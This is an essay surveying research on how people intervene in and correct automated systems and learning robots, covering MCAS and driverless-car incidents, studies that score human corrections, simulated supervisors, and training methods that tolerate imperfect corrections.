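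Intervening did not give these crews control, whereas Ross and colleagues' *u* assumes an expert who finishes the run alone. MCAS kept acting between the pilots' corrections. Only one of the two crews switched it off, and by then it had put the plane in a state that was tiring to hold.

The third flight was the Lion Air plane's previous flight, with a different crew. They countered several activations before the captain used the cut-out switches. He turned them back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he turned them off for the rest of the flight. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed safely, and the captain told an engineer about the alerts. If the plane had not crashed on its next flight, the only record of this takeover might have been a maintenance entry.

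### Remote advice to driverless cars

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over. When its software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a query to a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a path while the software keeps control. The assistant's response is on-policy feedback because the car's own driving led to the situation, but the response may be only one word.

On 12 January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. It sent a request for help after several other vehicles had illegally driven past the bus, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. The request read "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the NTSB reports. Nobody was hurt.

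The car had correctly stopped for the bus, but the human assistant's answer led it to pass. The usual explanations for a bad takeover don't fit well here, because the car was standing still and the assistant didn't have to steer. However, the assistant had to judge the scene from more than a thousand miles away, and the other vehicles passing the bus may have made it look as if the signals were off. If a company used such an answer as a training label, the system would learn that it can pass a bus with its stop arms out.

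It is unclear how often wrong answers play a part. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) mentions another incident two days later, and at least 19 that Texas officials had counted before Waymo issued a recall in December 2025. Waymo blamed a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company had updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do.

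A year later, the US road safety regulator opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), citing the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the software update. The review is meant to establish what caused them, and it is not yet known whether the remote staff were responsible.

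Remote assistants seem better suited to situations where the car can wait. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, the car itself braked. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has also raised concerns about companies' use of remote assistants. The Austin case doesn't show how often these assistants are wrong, because the many answers that cause no trouble don't make the news. To estimate an error rate, a company would have to check a random sample of its assistants' answers against recordings of the road.

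## Robot studies that score human corrections against a better action

Robot researchers can record the states in which people corrected a machine, work out a better action for each one, and measure how far the person's action fell short. This check is missing from the school-bus case. The better action can come from the person's own demonstration, a route planner, or a policy that a computer learned by trial and error. A good correction can get a bad score if it is compared with the wrong action.

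### Labelling a recording

The oldest of these experiments is the 2016 object-pushing study by Laskey and colleagues. The ten participants were students at Berkeley. The robot arm could only rotate at its base and extend or retract. An attempt succeeded if the centre of one object ended up at least 10 centimetres from the centres of the others. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, which were used in two training sets of 60. For one set, the student gave 40 more demonstrations. For the other, the robot made 40 attempts under its own policy and the student labelled the recordings afterwards. The policy was retrained after the first 20 of these attempts.

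The researchers tested each policy from 30 new starting positions. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and those trained partly on retroactive labels about 40 percent. So the labelled runs taught the robot less than extra demonstrations would have, even though they covered states the robot had reached.

The problem could lie in either the states or the labels. The robot's own attempts took it into a wide range of positions, and in some of them it would have had to back up or change direction sharply. Policies trained partly on labels also predicted held-out actions from their own training sets less accurately, with an average error of 3.4 millimetres, compared with 2.1 for the other policies. A single step could cover at most 10 millimetres. But complicated manoeuvres and inconsistent labels are both hard to predict, so the larger error is consistent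 with either explanation.

The researchers examined the labels directly by having five of the students try to reproduce their own movements, from five new demonstrations each. The correlation between the labels and the original movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending and retracting the arm. Squared, these figures mean that the labels accounted for 36 percent of the variation in rotation and 5 percent in extension. A student who always entered movements twice as large as the real ones would still have had a perfect correlation of 1, so the problem wasn't simply that the students pushed too hard or too softly.

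The students had reached these states themselves, so the low correlations are evidence of a problem with the labelling method, not with the states the robot gets into. Bad labels probably explain part of the gap between 60 and 40 percent, but the experiment can't show how much.

Schrum and colleagues, whose network adjusts labels for each person's corrective style, measured the labels against computed steering. Participants watched twelve prepared recordings of a simulated car heading for an orange ball and turned a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered. At each moment, a planning program found the best route around the obstacles, and a standard steering controller worked out how to follow it. On a recording the researchers had kept out of training, the network improved the labels by 63 percent, but this relative figure doesn't show how bad the labels were to begin with.

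Here too, the method may have caused some of the errors. The car didn't respond to the steering wheel, so a driver who expected it to turn might have kept turning the wheel. The program also counted only one route as correct, so a driver who went around the other side of an obstacle would have scored poorly for steering that might have worked.

### Corrections in a robot that responds

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far, because its participants took real control. The researchers studied how people correct robots before designing Q-OIL, a training method that uses corrections to guide a robot's exploration. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, such as picking up a can and placing it. A person was in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 time steps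 across the 24 runs.

For each task, the researchers trained a separate reference policy by trial and error, together with estimates of how good each action is in each state. They used these to score every human action:

score = *n*(*s*, *a*) / *n*(*s*, *a*\*)

Here *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of steps it takes to reach the goal if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the reference policy. The action *a*\* is the best one according to the reference policy. A perfect correction scores 1.

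Suppose the robot can reach the goal in ten steps if it takes the best action. A correction that leads to 12 steps scores 1.2, and one that leads to 20 scores 2. The average correction in the study scored 3.16, or about 32 steps in this example. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91, or about 19 steps. Corrections scored worse than demonstrations for every participant. The reference policy scored 1.00, but only because the formula uses that policy's choices as the standard.

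A bad score for a single action doesn't necessarily mean the whole takeover was bad, so Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured progress over each stretch of human control. They took the estimated number of steps to the goal at the start, subtracted the estimated number at the end, and divided by the number of steps in the stretch. If a person takes over for ten steps and brings the robot from 30 steps away to 24, the result is 0.6. If the robot ends up 33 steps away, the result is −0.3. The reference policy gets 1, because each of its steps brings the goal one step closer.

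By this measure, 83.0 percent of the stretches were slower than the reference policy, which isn't surprising because the policy was trained for the task. The 30.1 percent that lost ground are more worrying. Both percentages cover only takeovers, so we don't know how often the same people would lose ground in a demonstration.

The study also compared each correction with what the robot would have done in the same state. The human action was better in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, and the low end of that range is hardly better than chance. But these percentages weight every correction equally, so one that stops the robot from dropping the can counts the same as one that saves half a step. A person whose action is better only slightly more than half the time could therefore still help a great deal.

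### Other reasons for a bad score

Corrections and demonstrations differed in more than who had been in control, so the comparison between 3.16 and 1.91 doesn't establish that people act worse when a machine has brought them into a situation.

They came from different states, and a correction often starts with the gripper in an awkward place. Dividing by *n*(*s*, *a*\*) adjusts for the distance to the goal, but not for how few good actions there are.

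The adjustment also gives the same mistake a worse score near the goal. A step in exactly the wrong direction adds two steps, because the robot has to undo it. This scores 12/10, or 1.2, with ten steps to go, and 3/1, or 3, with one step to go. If people corrected the robot more often when it was hovering just above its target, the average score for corrections would rise even if their actions were no worse than in demonstrations.

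The controls were also unusual. Participants used a SpaceMouse, a kind of joystick that moves in several directions, to move the robot's hand and open or close the gripper, but they couldn't rotate the hand. Teegavarapu and colleagues restricted the controls to make timely corrections easier, which may well have worked. But the robots in their simulations without human participants had more freedom of movement. If the reference policies also had that freedom, participants sometimes couldn't enter the best action.

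The reference policy can also introduce error into the scores. The researchers inferred the number of steps to the goal from the policy's value estimates, in which reaching the goal after *n* steps is worth γ<sup>*n*</sup>, where γ is slightly less than 1. In their experiments γ was 0.99, so one step from the goal is worth 0.99 and three steps are worth about 0.97. If the estimate for a perfect last step is too low by 0.02, its score triples. With ten steps to go, the same error would add only about a fifth. Learned estimates also tend to be least reliable in states that the policy rarely visited in training, and a struggling robot may get into many of those.

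The estimates may not have been exact. If the reference policy took the fastest route and its estimates were correct, no human takeover could be faster, yet 17 percent of the takeovers were at least as fast.

A correction can also look like a mistake because it follows a different plan. In the states where people had intervened, the final policy's actions had higher estimated values than the human ones, although both the people and the policy succeeded in roughly 70 to 80 percent of attempts. Teegavarapu and colleagues think that the people and the robot often used different solutions, such as grasping an object from the right or from the left. If the reference policy has only learned to grasp from the left, a person who moves round to the right will seem to be making things worse. Some of the 30.1 percent may therefore be workable plans that the reference policy hadn't learned.

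The difference between corrections and demonstrations appears for every participant, so its direction is easier to believe than its size. Its cause is unknown. Researchers could investigate it in a simulator, which can restore a state exactly. They could load the states in which takeovers began, let people look at the scene calmly before acting, and compare their actions with the original corrections. If people did just as badly, the likely cause would be hard states or hard controls, whereas a much better result would suggest that the moment of taking over was the likely cause.

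Evidence from a physical robot suggests that the controls greatly affect how well people can make corrections. *ROVE* (2026), by researchers at the robotics company XPENG and three universities, describes corrections of a humanoid robot with human-like hands. When a supervisor saw a failure coming, they paused the robot, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset matched their own posture to the robot's before taking control. Although this gave operators time to get ready, even skilled ones often hesitated at first, pulled the hand back, or took a while to adapt to the robot's position. The researchers blame the number of joints, the imperfect translation of human movements into robot movements, and the lack of any sense of touch.

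These awkward starts affected what the robot learned. In both tasks, erasing writing from a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, a policy that copied every correction did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated as the operators had. But with training that favoured the more successful parts of the data, success rose from 45.0 to 80.0 percent at the whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 percent at the toaster. The researchers tested each policy only 20 or 30 times. The gains also reflect the robot's own attempts and videos of people doing the tasks, not just the corrections.

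### What makes people step in

In the *Q-OIL* data, before a person took over, the robot had typically stopped getting closer to the goal or had started to fall back. The quality of its current action was nearly the same when people intervened as when they didn't. This makes sense because a single clumsy movement is hard to distinguish from the start of a good one, but a robot that has been fumbling for a while obviously needs help. Many models of supervisors instead assume that people react to what the robot is doing at that moment.

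Using recent progress, Teegavarapu and colleagues predicted 61 percent of the interventions in held-out data, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on the current action. However, more than four in five of the interventions they predicted didn't happen, so much of what makes people step in remains unexplained. The instructions may also have shaped the result. Participants were told to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so following the instructions would lead them to step in after stalls.

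Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied people who could correct a physical robot arm at any time. The arm carried coloured shapes to a board with a matching hole for each, but sometimes it headed for the wrong hole or for no hole. The 120 participants could take hold of the arm and push it to the right place, and they gave 3,585 corrections.

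The researchers trained a network to predict the first correction in each run from seven features of the robot's movement, such as direction and efficiency. It did better than a version that used only path efficiency, the feature many earlier models rely on. They conclude that people's decisions depend on the whole preceding movement, not just the current state. That may be true, but the comparison tests this only weakly, because both versions had access to the earlier movement. The comparison shows more clearly that people respond to several features at once.

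One result complicates the idea that people react to stalls. The predictions improved when the researchers removed the distance to the goal from the inputs, although a network would need something like this distance to detect that the robot had stopped making progress. But this arm followed a planned path and didn't get stuck the way a learning robot does, so people had no such stalls to react to.

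Many participants waited until the robot had almost finished its movement before correcting it, and early corrections made up only 6.5 percent of the data. But people usually let go of the arm very close to the right hole. Judged by where the shape ended up, these corrections look much better than those in *Q-OIL* or *ROVE*. Pushing an arm by hand towards a hole in plain view is much easier than steering one with a joystick or a headset, so the low scores in the other experiments may have as much to do with the equipment as with the people.

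### Supervising a better robot

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study using the same task, varied how often the robot was on course to succeed. Sixty people each watched 64 attempts. For half the participants, the robot was on course to succeed in 25 percent of attempts, and for the other half, in 75 percent. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, it wasn't learning, and everyone got the full bonus.

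The study also varied how easily people could tell where the robot was going. One group saw efficient, direct movements. A second group saw legible movements, which exaggerate the direction early so that an observer can guess the target. A third group saw misleading movements that started towards the wrong holes.

People corrected a competent robot earlier than an incompetent one when the robots' movements were direct or legible. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought people would trust the competent robot. With direct movements, people stepped in when the competent robot had 14.2 percent of its path left, compared with 4.6 percent for the incompetent one. With legible movements, the figures were 16.1 and 4.4 percent.

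Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and correct it at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one more of a chance to recover. A more practical reason may be that someone who has to correct three attempts in four can save effort by letting the arm carry the shape most of the way and pushing it only at the end. In either case, the timing of a correction depends on the robot's track record as well as its current error.

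The published error rates tell a similar story at first sight.

| Published average | Robot on course to succeed in 25% of attempts | Robot on course to succeed in 75% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of failures among uncorrected attempts | 4.1% | 7.1% |

According to these figures, people missed more of the bad robot's failures and interfered more with the good robot's successes, but the figures are inconsistent. The bad robot was heading for 48 failures and 16 successes. If people left 11.3 percent of the failures uncorrected, they missed about five. They left at most 16 successes alone, so failures should make up at least about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts, but the published share is 4.1 percent.

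The numbers do fit if the paper swapped the rate of missed failures with the share of failures among uncorrected attempts. Missing 4.1 percent of 48 failures is about two misses, and two failures among about 18 uncorrected attempts is 11 percent, close to the published 11.3. The good robot's figures also roughly agree after the swap.

If this is what happened, people missed a larger share of the good robot's failures (7.1 percent) than of the bad one's (4.1 percent), as the researchers had predicted. That would also fit the complacency that investigators found in Tempe. The rates for unnecessary corrections may have the same problem. If 2.0 and 9.8 percent are shares of all corrections, the good robot would tend to have the higher share even with equally careful supervisors, because it had three times as many successes for them to interfere with. Until someone checks the data, the timing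 results are safer to use.

Legible movements didn't significantly change how often people made the wrong decision, but with only ten people in each combination of competence and movement, the study could have missed a moderate effect. People who pushed harder tended to place the shape slightly more precisely. This link was weaker when the bad robot moved legibly than when it moved directly. Many learning methods assume that people trade precision against effort, and these results support that assumption only loosely.

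### Ratings that depend on the learner's past

Ratings also change with the learner's track record. The best-known experiment on this, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), held nearly everything else fixed. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, the trainer rated the dog's move on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

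The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. Depending on the group, it spent the first two runs walking straight through the green squares ("bad"), taking an unnecessarily long way around them ("alright"), or taking the shortest permitted route ("good"). In the third run, every dog took the "alright" route. These are the average ratings for its first step:

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Average rating of the same step in the third run |
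|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The dogs stood on the same square and took the same step, but trainers tended to reward it after bad behaviour and punish it otherwise. This is close to the ideal comparison described at the start, because only the dogs' history differs. However, the result is about ratings, and a trainer who punishes the step in one group and rewards it in another might still name the same best route in both.

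MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is a sensible way to teach. A trainer can praise a small improvement and later punish the same behaviour once the learner is capable of more. Praise can also fade as a good habit forms, which saves the trainer work. They describe such feedback by the advantage of an action,

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

where Q(*s*, *a*) is how well things go after action *a*, and V(*s*) is how well they go on average under the learner's current policy. Say the bad route is worth 0, the alright route 6 and the good route 10. Taking the alright route then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that is usually bad, 0 for one that is usually alright and −4 for one that is usually good.

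The ratings only partly follow this pattern. Trainers of the "alright" dogs should have given ratings near zero, but their average was −18.3. They may have been annoyed that the dog hadn't improved, which the formula doesn't capture. The experiment is still the standard reference. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it as showing that trainers reward improvement relative to the learner's current ability, and recommends treating their feedback as an advantage. The evidence that trainers reward improvement is stronger than the evidence for treating their feedback as an advantage.

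A learner that treats such ratings as estimates of how good an action is can lose behavior it has already learned. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot and TAMER, an older method that interprets ratings this way. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. Because one reward was less than the many it had received before, TAMER lowered its estimate of how good staying still was, and the robot drove forward.

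Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for shifting standards in a much larger set of ratings. Fifty people had each rated a learning program continuously as it played a bowling video game for five minutes, and a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek for ten minutes each. The researchers used an image-recognition network to place similar moments of play close together on a map, and coloured each moment by its rating. Neighbouring moments often had very different ratings, especially in the two longer games. Ji and Chen interpret this as the raters raising their expectations over time, praising exploration early on and criticising it later.

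Tired or inattentive raters would produce a similar map, as would a network that doesn't capture details that matter to people. The maps show how ratings vary between similar moments, but not when in the session people gave them. Rising expectations would make ratings of the same behaviour fall steadily over a session, while random lapses would make them vary without a trend.

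## Simulated supervisors and the cost of late or weak corrections

In the robot studies, people's delay, skill and equipment all affected the corrections at once, so it was hard to tell how much each harmed the robot's learning. Researchers can separate these effects by replacing the person with a program that takes over according to a rule they choose, then follows a policy whose success rate they have measured. They can vary the program's delay and skill independently.

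Programs can also supervise more training than most volunteers would tolerate. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained robots over 100 rounds of five runs each, and repeated this for many combinations of task, method and skill level. Programs are also necessary for tasks that are too difficult for people, such as controlling a simulated humanoid. But the results apply to human supervisors only if the programs behave enough like them.

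### From seconds to uncorrected actions

The average takeover time in the driving experiments was 2.72 seconds. Luo and colleagues' physical robot arm received ten commands a second, so it would carry out about 27 actions before a supervisor as slow as the average driver made the first correction. The arm's attempts lasted at most 50 actions, so more than half of an attempt could pass uncorrected.

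A robot that learns only from what the supervisor does after taking over gets no instruction for those 27 actions, so its data include examples of escaping a bad state but not of avoiding one. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* gives the example of a supervisor who takes over just before a robot crashes into a tree. This teaches the robot to steer away from trees, but perhaps not to stay on its path.

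An attentive robot operator, already watching when something goes wrong, may react in fewer than 27 actions. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues observed an average reaction time of 2 seconds, or about 15 actions at their robot's speed. Only one person supervised each task, so other operators could be much faster or slower. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), the 13 people training a robot controller had a reaction delay of about 0.66 seconds. That would be about seven actions at ten decisions a second, but these people didn't have to take over from a robot in the middle of a task.

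### Waiting for errors to add up

A program could simply wait a fixed number of seconds after each error. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* uses a more flexible rule, in which the supervisor adds up the robot's recent errors and takes over at time *t* if

Σ *c*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*) > α, summed from *i* = *t* − *w* to *t*

Here *c* measures how bad each action was, *w* sets how far back the supervisor looks, and α is how much error they tolerate. A focused supervisor has a low α and a distracted one a high α.

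Suppose *w* is 30, so the sum covers 31 actions, and each action has an error of 0.2. A supervisor with α = 1 takes over after the sixth action, and one with α = 3 after the sixteenth, which is one second later at ten actions a second. A single error of 5 would make both step in immediately. But if each action has an error of only 0.02, the sum never exceeds 0.62 and neither supervisor ever steps in. This is a more extreme version of the pattern in the driving simulator with the drifting car, where people responded more slowly to milder failures.

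The researchers used this rule to test the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid. The expert was a program that could already do the task, and *c* was the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's. They trained policies on three equal-sized sets of expert data, using the human-gated method of Kelly and colleagues.

| Average delay in the data | Reward | Termination |
|---|---|---|
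| Low | 4165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3343 | 6.69 |

The paper gives no unit for the termination figures. They are probably the percentage of runs that ended early, because the driving results express termination as a rate between 0 and 1. From low to high delay, the reward fell by about 20 percent and terminations roughly tripled. The difference between average and high delay is less certain, since it is not much larger than the standard deviation of either result.

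The same expert supplied all the corrections, and the amount of data was the same, so the likely explanation is that late corrections came from less useful states. However, raising α both delays the supervisor and makes them ignore some small errors entirely, so the experiment tests lateness and leniency together. The datasets are labelled only as low, average and high delay, so we can't tell where an operator with a two-second reaction time would fall.

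Stepping in early isn't always best if the robot also learns from its own trial and error. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions significantly affected training on a physical robot, but advises against helping constantly. It recommends that the operator complete the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts, then let it explore until time runs out, even after it has gone badly wrong. The operator should demonstrate the whole task again only after five failures in a row. This advice comes from experience with a single operator, not from a controlled comparison. The advice is compatible with the humanoid result, because a robot that learns only by copying gains nothing from being left to explore.

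### Correctors who aren't very good at the task

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of skill by using correctors of several skill levels on three simulated tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. The learners copied the corrections, again using Kelly and colleagues' method. A score of 100 corresponds to the performance of a reference expert.

In one version, the corrector took over whenever its own action would have differed enough from the learner's. In another, it took over at random moments and was in control 85 percent of the time.

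| Task | Corrector's own score | Learner's score, takeovers on disagreement | Learner's score, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 73 | 74 |
| Pen | about 40 | 60 | 29 |
| Pen | about 10 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking | about 110 | 54 | 113 |
| Walking | about 70 | 45 | 70 |
| Walking | about 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 80 | 87 |
| Hopping | about 40 | 41 | 43 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 24 |

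With random takeovers, most learners ended up roughly as good as their corrector. This makes sense, since the corrector did most of the task and the learner copied it.

Bad corrections could be worse than none. Policies trained only on demonstrations scored 54 on the pen task, 44 at walking and 65 at hopping. Learners with the weakest correctors scored much lower on every task, although they had started with good demonstrations. When takeovers depend on disagreement, poor timing may explain part of the harm, because a weak corrector will interrupt a good action that differs from what it would have done. But these learners also scored well below the demonstration-only policies when takeovers were timed at random, so the correctors' poor actions must account for much of the harm.

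Luo and colleagues also separated skill at judging from skill at acting. They trained the walker to avoid being interrupted, with one policy (the judge) deciding when to interrupt and another (the corrector) supplying the corrections. With a good judge and a corrector that scored only about 20 on its own, the walker scored 103. With a poor judge, it scored 34 with the same corrector and 79 with an excellent one, though the 79 varied greatly between runs. For this kind of learner, a supervisor who recognises mistakes but can't fix them is still very useful. Many human supervisors may be like this, especially if they have to make corrections with a joystick.

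Teegavarapu and colleagues compared more training methods on three simulated robot-arm tasks, using partly trained policies as correctors. They grouped the correctors into four tiers by their success rate on each task.

| Tier | Corrector's success rates on the three tasks |
|---|---|
| Low | 42%, 44%, 58% |
| Medium | 60%, 80%, 72% |
| High | 68%, 94%, 82% |
| Perfect | 100% on all three |

Most methods learned quickly from perfect correctors, and simply copying the corrections worked about as well as more complicated methods. All the methods did worse with weaker correctors, but the researchers' own method, Q-OIL, declined less than the others, and the gap was widest with the weakest tier of correctors. A ranking of methods based on perfect correctors may therefore be a poor guide to choosing one to use with people.

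Random errors seem to do much less damage. Laskey and colleagues generated 100 grid worlds of 15 by 15 squares, in which a robot that sometimes slipped to the wrong square had to reach a goal while avoiding penalty squares. A program supplied the training labels by calculating the best action for every square. In one test, the researchers replaced each label with a random action 30 percent of the time. The robot needed more data than with clean labels, but it still reached the supervisor's level, at similar rates with demonstrations and DAgger.

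If the random labels were spread evenly over the five actions, the right action would still get 76 percent of the labels and each wrong action only 6 percent. A partly trained policy may instead make the same mistake every time it reaches a certain state, and more data won't average that out. The grid-world test also favored demonstrations, because the noise affected only the recorded labels, not where the robot went.

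### Whether simulated supervisors resemble people

A policy and a person that both succeed 50 percent of the time may fail in completely different ways, but most research on the realism of simulated supervisors is about when they step in.

Luo and colleagues simulated the supervisor with an action-error model. This supervisor steps in with a high probability, such as 95 percent, when the value of the action it would take exceeds the value of the robot's action by more than a set margin. They acknowledge that real people may not behave this way, and they also tested their training method with a human operator. The test showed that the method can work with a person, but not that the person followed the model.

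Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, point out that people usually have to decide before they see the robot's next action. In their model, the supervisor compares their own action with what they expect the robot to do:

P(step in) = Φ(Q(*s*, own action) − expected Q(*s*, robot's action) − *c*)

Q is how well things go after an action, *c* is the effort of taking over, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If a robot arm is moving quickly towards a jar on the edge of a counter, the model gives a takeover a higher probability when the jar is glass than when it is plastic, because knocking it off would do more harm.

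Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people supervising a physical robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that the person wouldn't step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it leaves out people who wait to see whether the robot will recover.

Human experts did intervene late like this when they supervised the simulated cars in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, sometimes because they were waiting to see if the car would correct itself and sometimes because they reacted too slowly. The researchers also raised α as the policy improved, on the assumption that people become more trusting and less attentive. This assumption fits the complacency seen in Tempe. But in the experiment with the shape-sorting robot arm, people mostly corrected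 a competent robot earlier than an incompetent one.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' stalled-progress model looks further back than the current action. The supervisor is more likely to step in if

V(*s<sub>t</sub>*) − V(*s<sub>t−k</sub>*) < δ

where V estimates how close the robot is to success, *k* is the number of steps to look back, and δ is a threshold. They compared its predictions with those of the action-error model on held-out data from their study of eight people. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that really happened, and recall is the share of real interventions that the model predicted.

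| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Action error | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the same rate as people | 0.084 | 0.084 |

For every 100 real interventions, the stalled-progress model would raise about 286 false alarms and the action-error model about 350. The stalled-progress model has better precision and recall, but it still predicts poorly what a particular person will do at a particular moment. Its advantage may also be somewhat inflated. Teegavarapu and colleagues chose *k* and δ to fit human data that they also describe as held out, and it isn't clear that they kept those data separate from the data used for the comparison.

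The name "stalled progress" is also a little misleading, because a robot that had merely stopped moving wouldn't meet the condition. The published settings are *k* = 9 and δ = −0.158, so V has to fall considerably within nine steps. For example, a robot 22 steps from the goal would have to end up about 44 steps away, which could happen if it dropped the object it was carrying.

A simulated supervisor may be useful for comparing training methods even if it can't predict individual takeovers, as long as the methods that do best with it also do best with people. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by ranking six methods by their final success rates with human supervisors and with each simulated one. The stalled-progress model produced the same ranking as people did (a rank correlation of 1.0), and the other models matched the human ranking less closely. The choice of model affected which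 methods looked good. For instance, Kelly and colleagues' method did relatively well under the action-error model, while random interventions favoured a method that adds corrections to the robot's own trial-and-error data.

If every order were equally likely, two rankings of six methods would match perfectly by chance only once in 720 times. But the human ranking comes from four people and two simulated tasks, so each method's position depends on eight runs. Two of the methods hardly learned anything in the time allowed, and their order could easily have been different with other people. Three of the others are closely related, since they are Q-OIL and two versions of it with a component removed. The result justifies trying the stalled-progress model on other tasks, but it doesn't yet justify using the model instead of people in the final test.

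The model also uses the same settings for everyone, although people differ in how long they wait. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone saw the same four recorded runs, in which the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. Participants could step in once per run by setting a new destination.

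Novices intervened earlier than people with more experience, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Experienced operators gave it more time to recover on its own, and one of them thought afterwards that waiting even longer might have helped. The researchers then continued each simulation to see how much of the tunnels the robot would explore. It explored more after interventions by intermediate and experienced operators than after those by novices. On average, novices' interventions led to no more exploration than leaving the robot alone.

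Only five participants were experienced, and the statistical analysis seems to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Experienced operators also chose better destinations, which may explain why their help was more useful, rather than their patience. Still, a simulated supervisor that delays only because it is distracted would misrepresent these operators. The supervisors who waited longest in the humanoid test produced the worst learners, whereas the people who waited longer in the tunnels gave more useful help.

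## Training methods that allow for imperfect corrections

A late or clumsy correction does more damage under some training methods than under others. A method that copies whatever the person did will copy their mistakes too. Other methods use only part of a correction, such as its timing or its general direction, and can produce a robot that does the task better than its supervisor.

### Copying the correction

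HG-DAgger, the human-gated method of Kelly and colleagues, depends most on the person's skill. It trains the policy to reproduce everything the person does between taking over and handing back control, so the person must step in early enough and then act well.

That was a fair assumption in Kelly and colleagues' own experiment, in which a real car had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road. The policy trained with HG-DAgger never hit an obstacle or left the road. The policy trained with basic DAgger hit one obstacle and left the road once, and the one trained only on demonstrations hit one obstacle and left the road six times. The test covered just five layouts of obstacles, and Kelly and colleagues present the result mainly as a reason for further testing. Stationary obstacles also make it easy for a driver to anticipate danger. The same method did much worse when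 the correctors were late, as in the humanoid simulation, or unskilled.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) also copies corrections, but gives them extra weight. The reason is that people tend to step in when a robot arm is struggling to enter a bottleneck, a narrow part of the task such as lining up a peg with a hole, and hand back control once the arm is through. A correction then shows both where the difficult part is and how to get past it. Without the extra weight, those few seconds could have little effect on training when the recording is long. But the weight also increases the effect of any clumsy movements in the correction, and an operator who has just taken over at a difficult moment is quite likely to be clumsy.

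Some methods also learn from the moments when nobody steps in. The bottleneck method and the one by Liu and colleagues copy the robot's own uncorrected actions, with various weights. Korkmaz and Bıyık use their model of when people intervene to estimate which actions the person would have preferred, based on whether they stepped in. In simulation, this came close to the best possible success rate after a handful of runs with interventions. On the physical arm, they trained on only 18 such runs, without demonstrations. All of these methods have trouble when the supervisor was looking away, because they count unnoticed errors as at least partly approved.

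### Learning from the moment of takeover

A takeover is also evidence that something went wrong beforehand. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues used this evidence in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) to train a car to avoid collisions with only about a minute of expert driving.

Their longer account, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), assumes that some combinations of situation and action are good enough, and that the expert leaves the robot alone as long as it stays among them, even if the expert would have acted differently. It also assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the robot strays and brings it back. The method therefore treats the robot's driving just before a takeover as bad and its earlier driving as good enough. It copies the expert's actions, but can also treat the first situations after the takeover as bad ones to be in.

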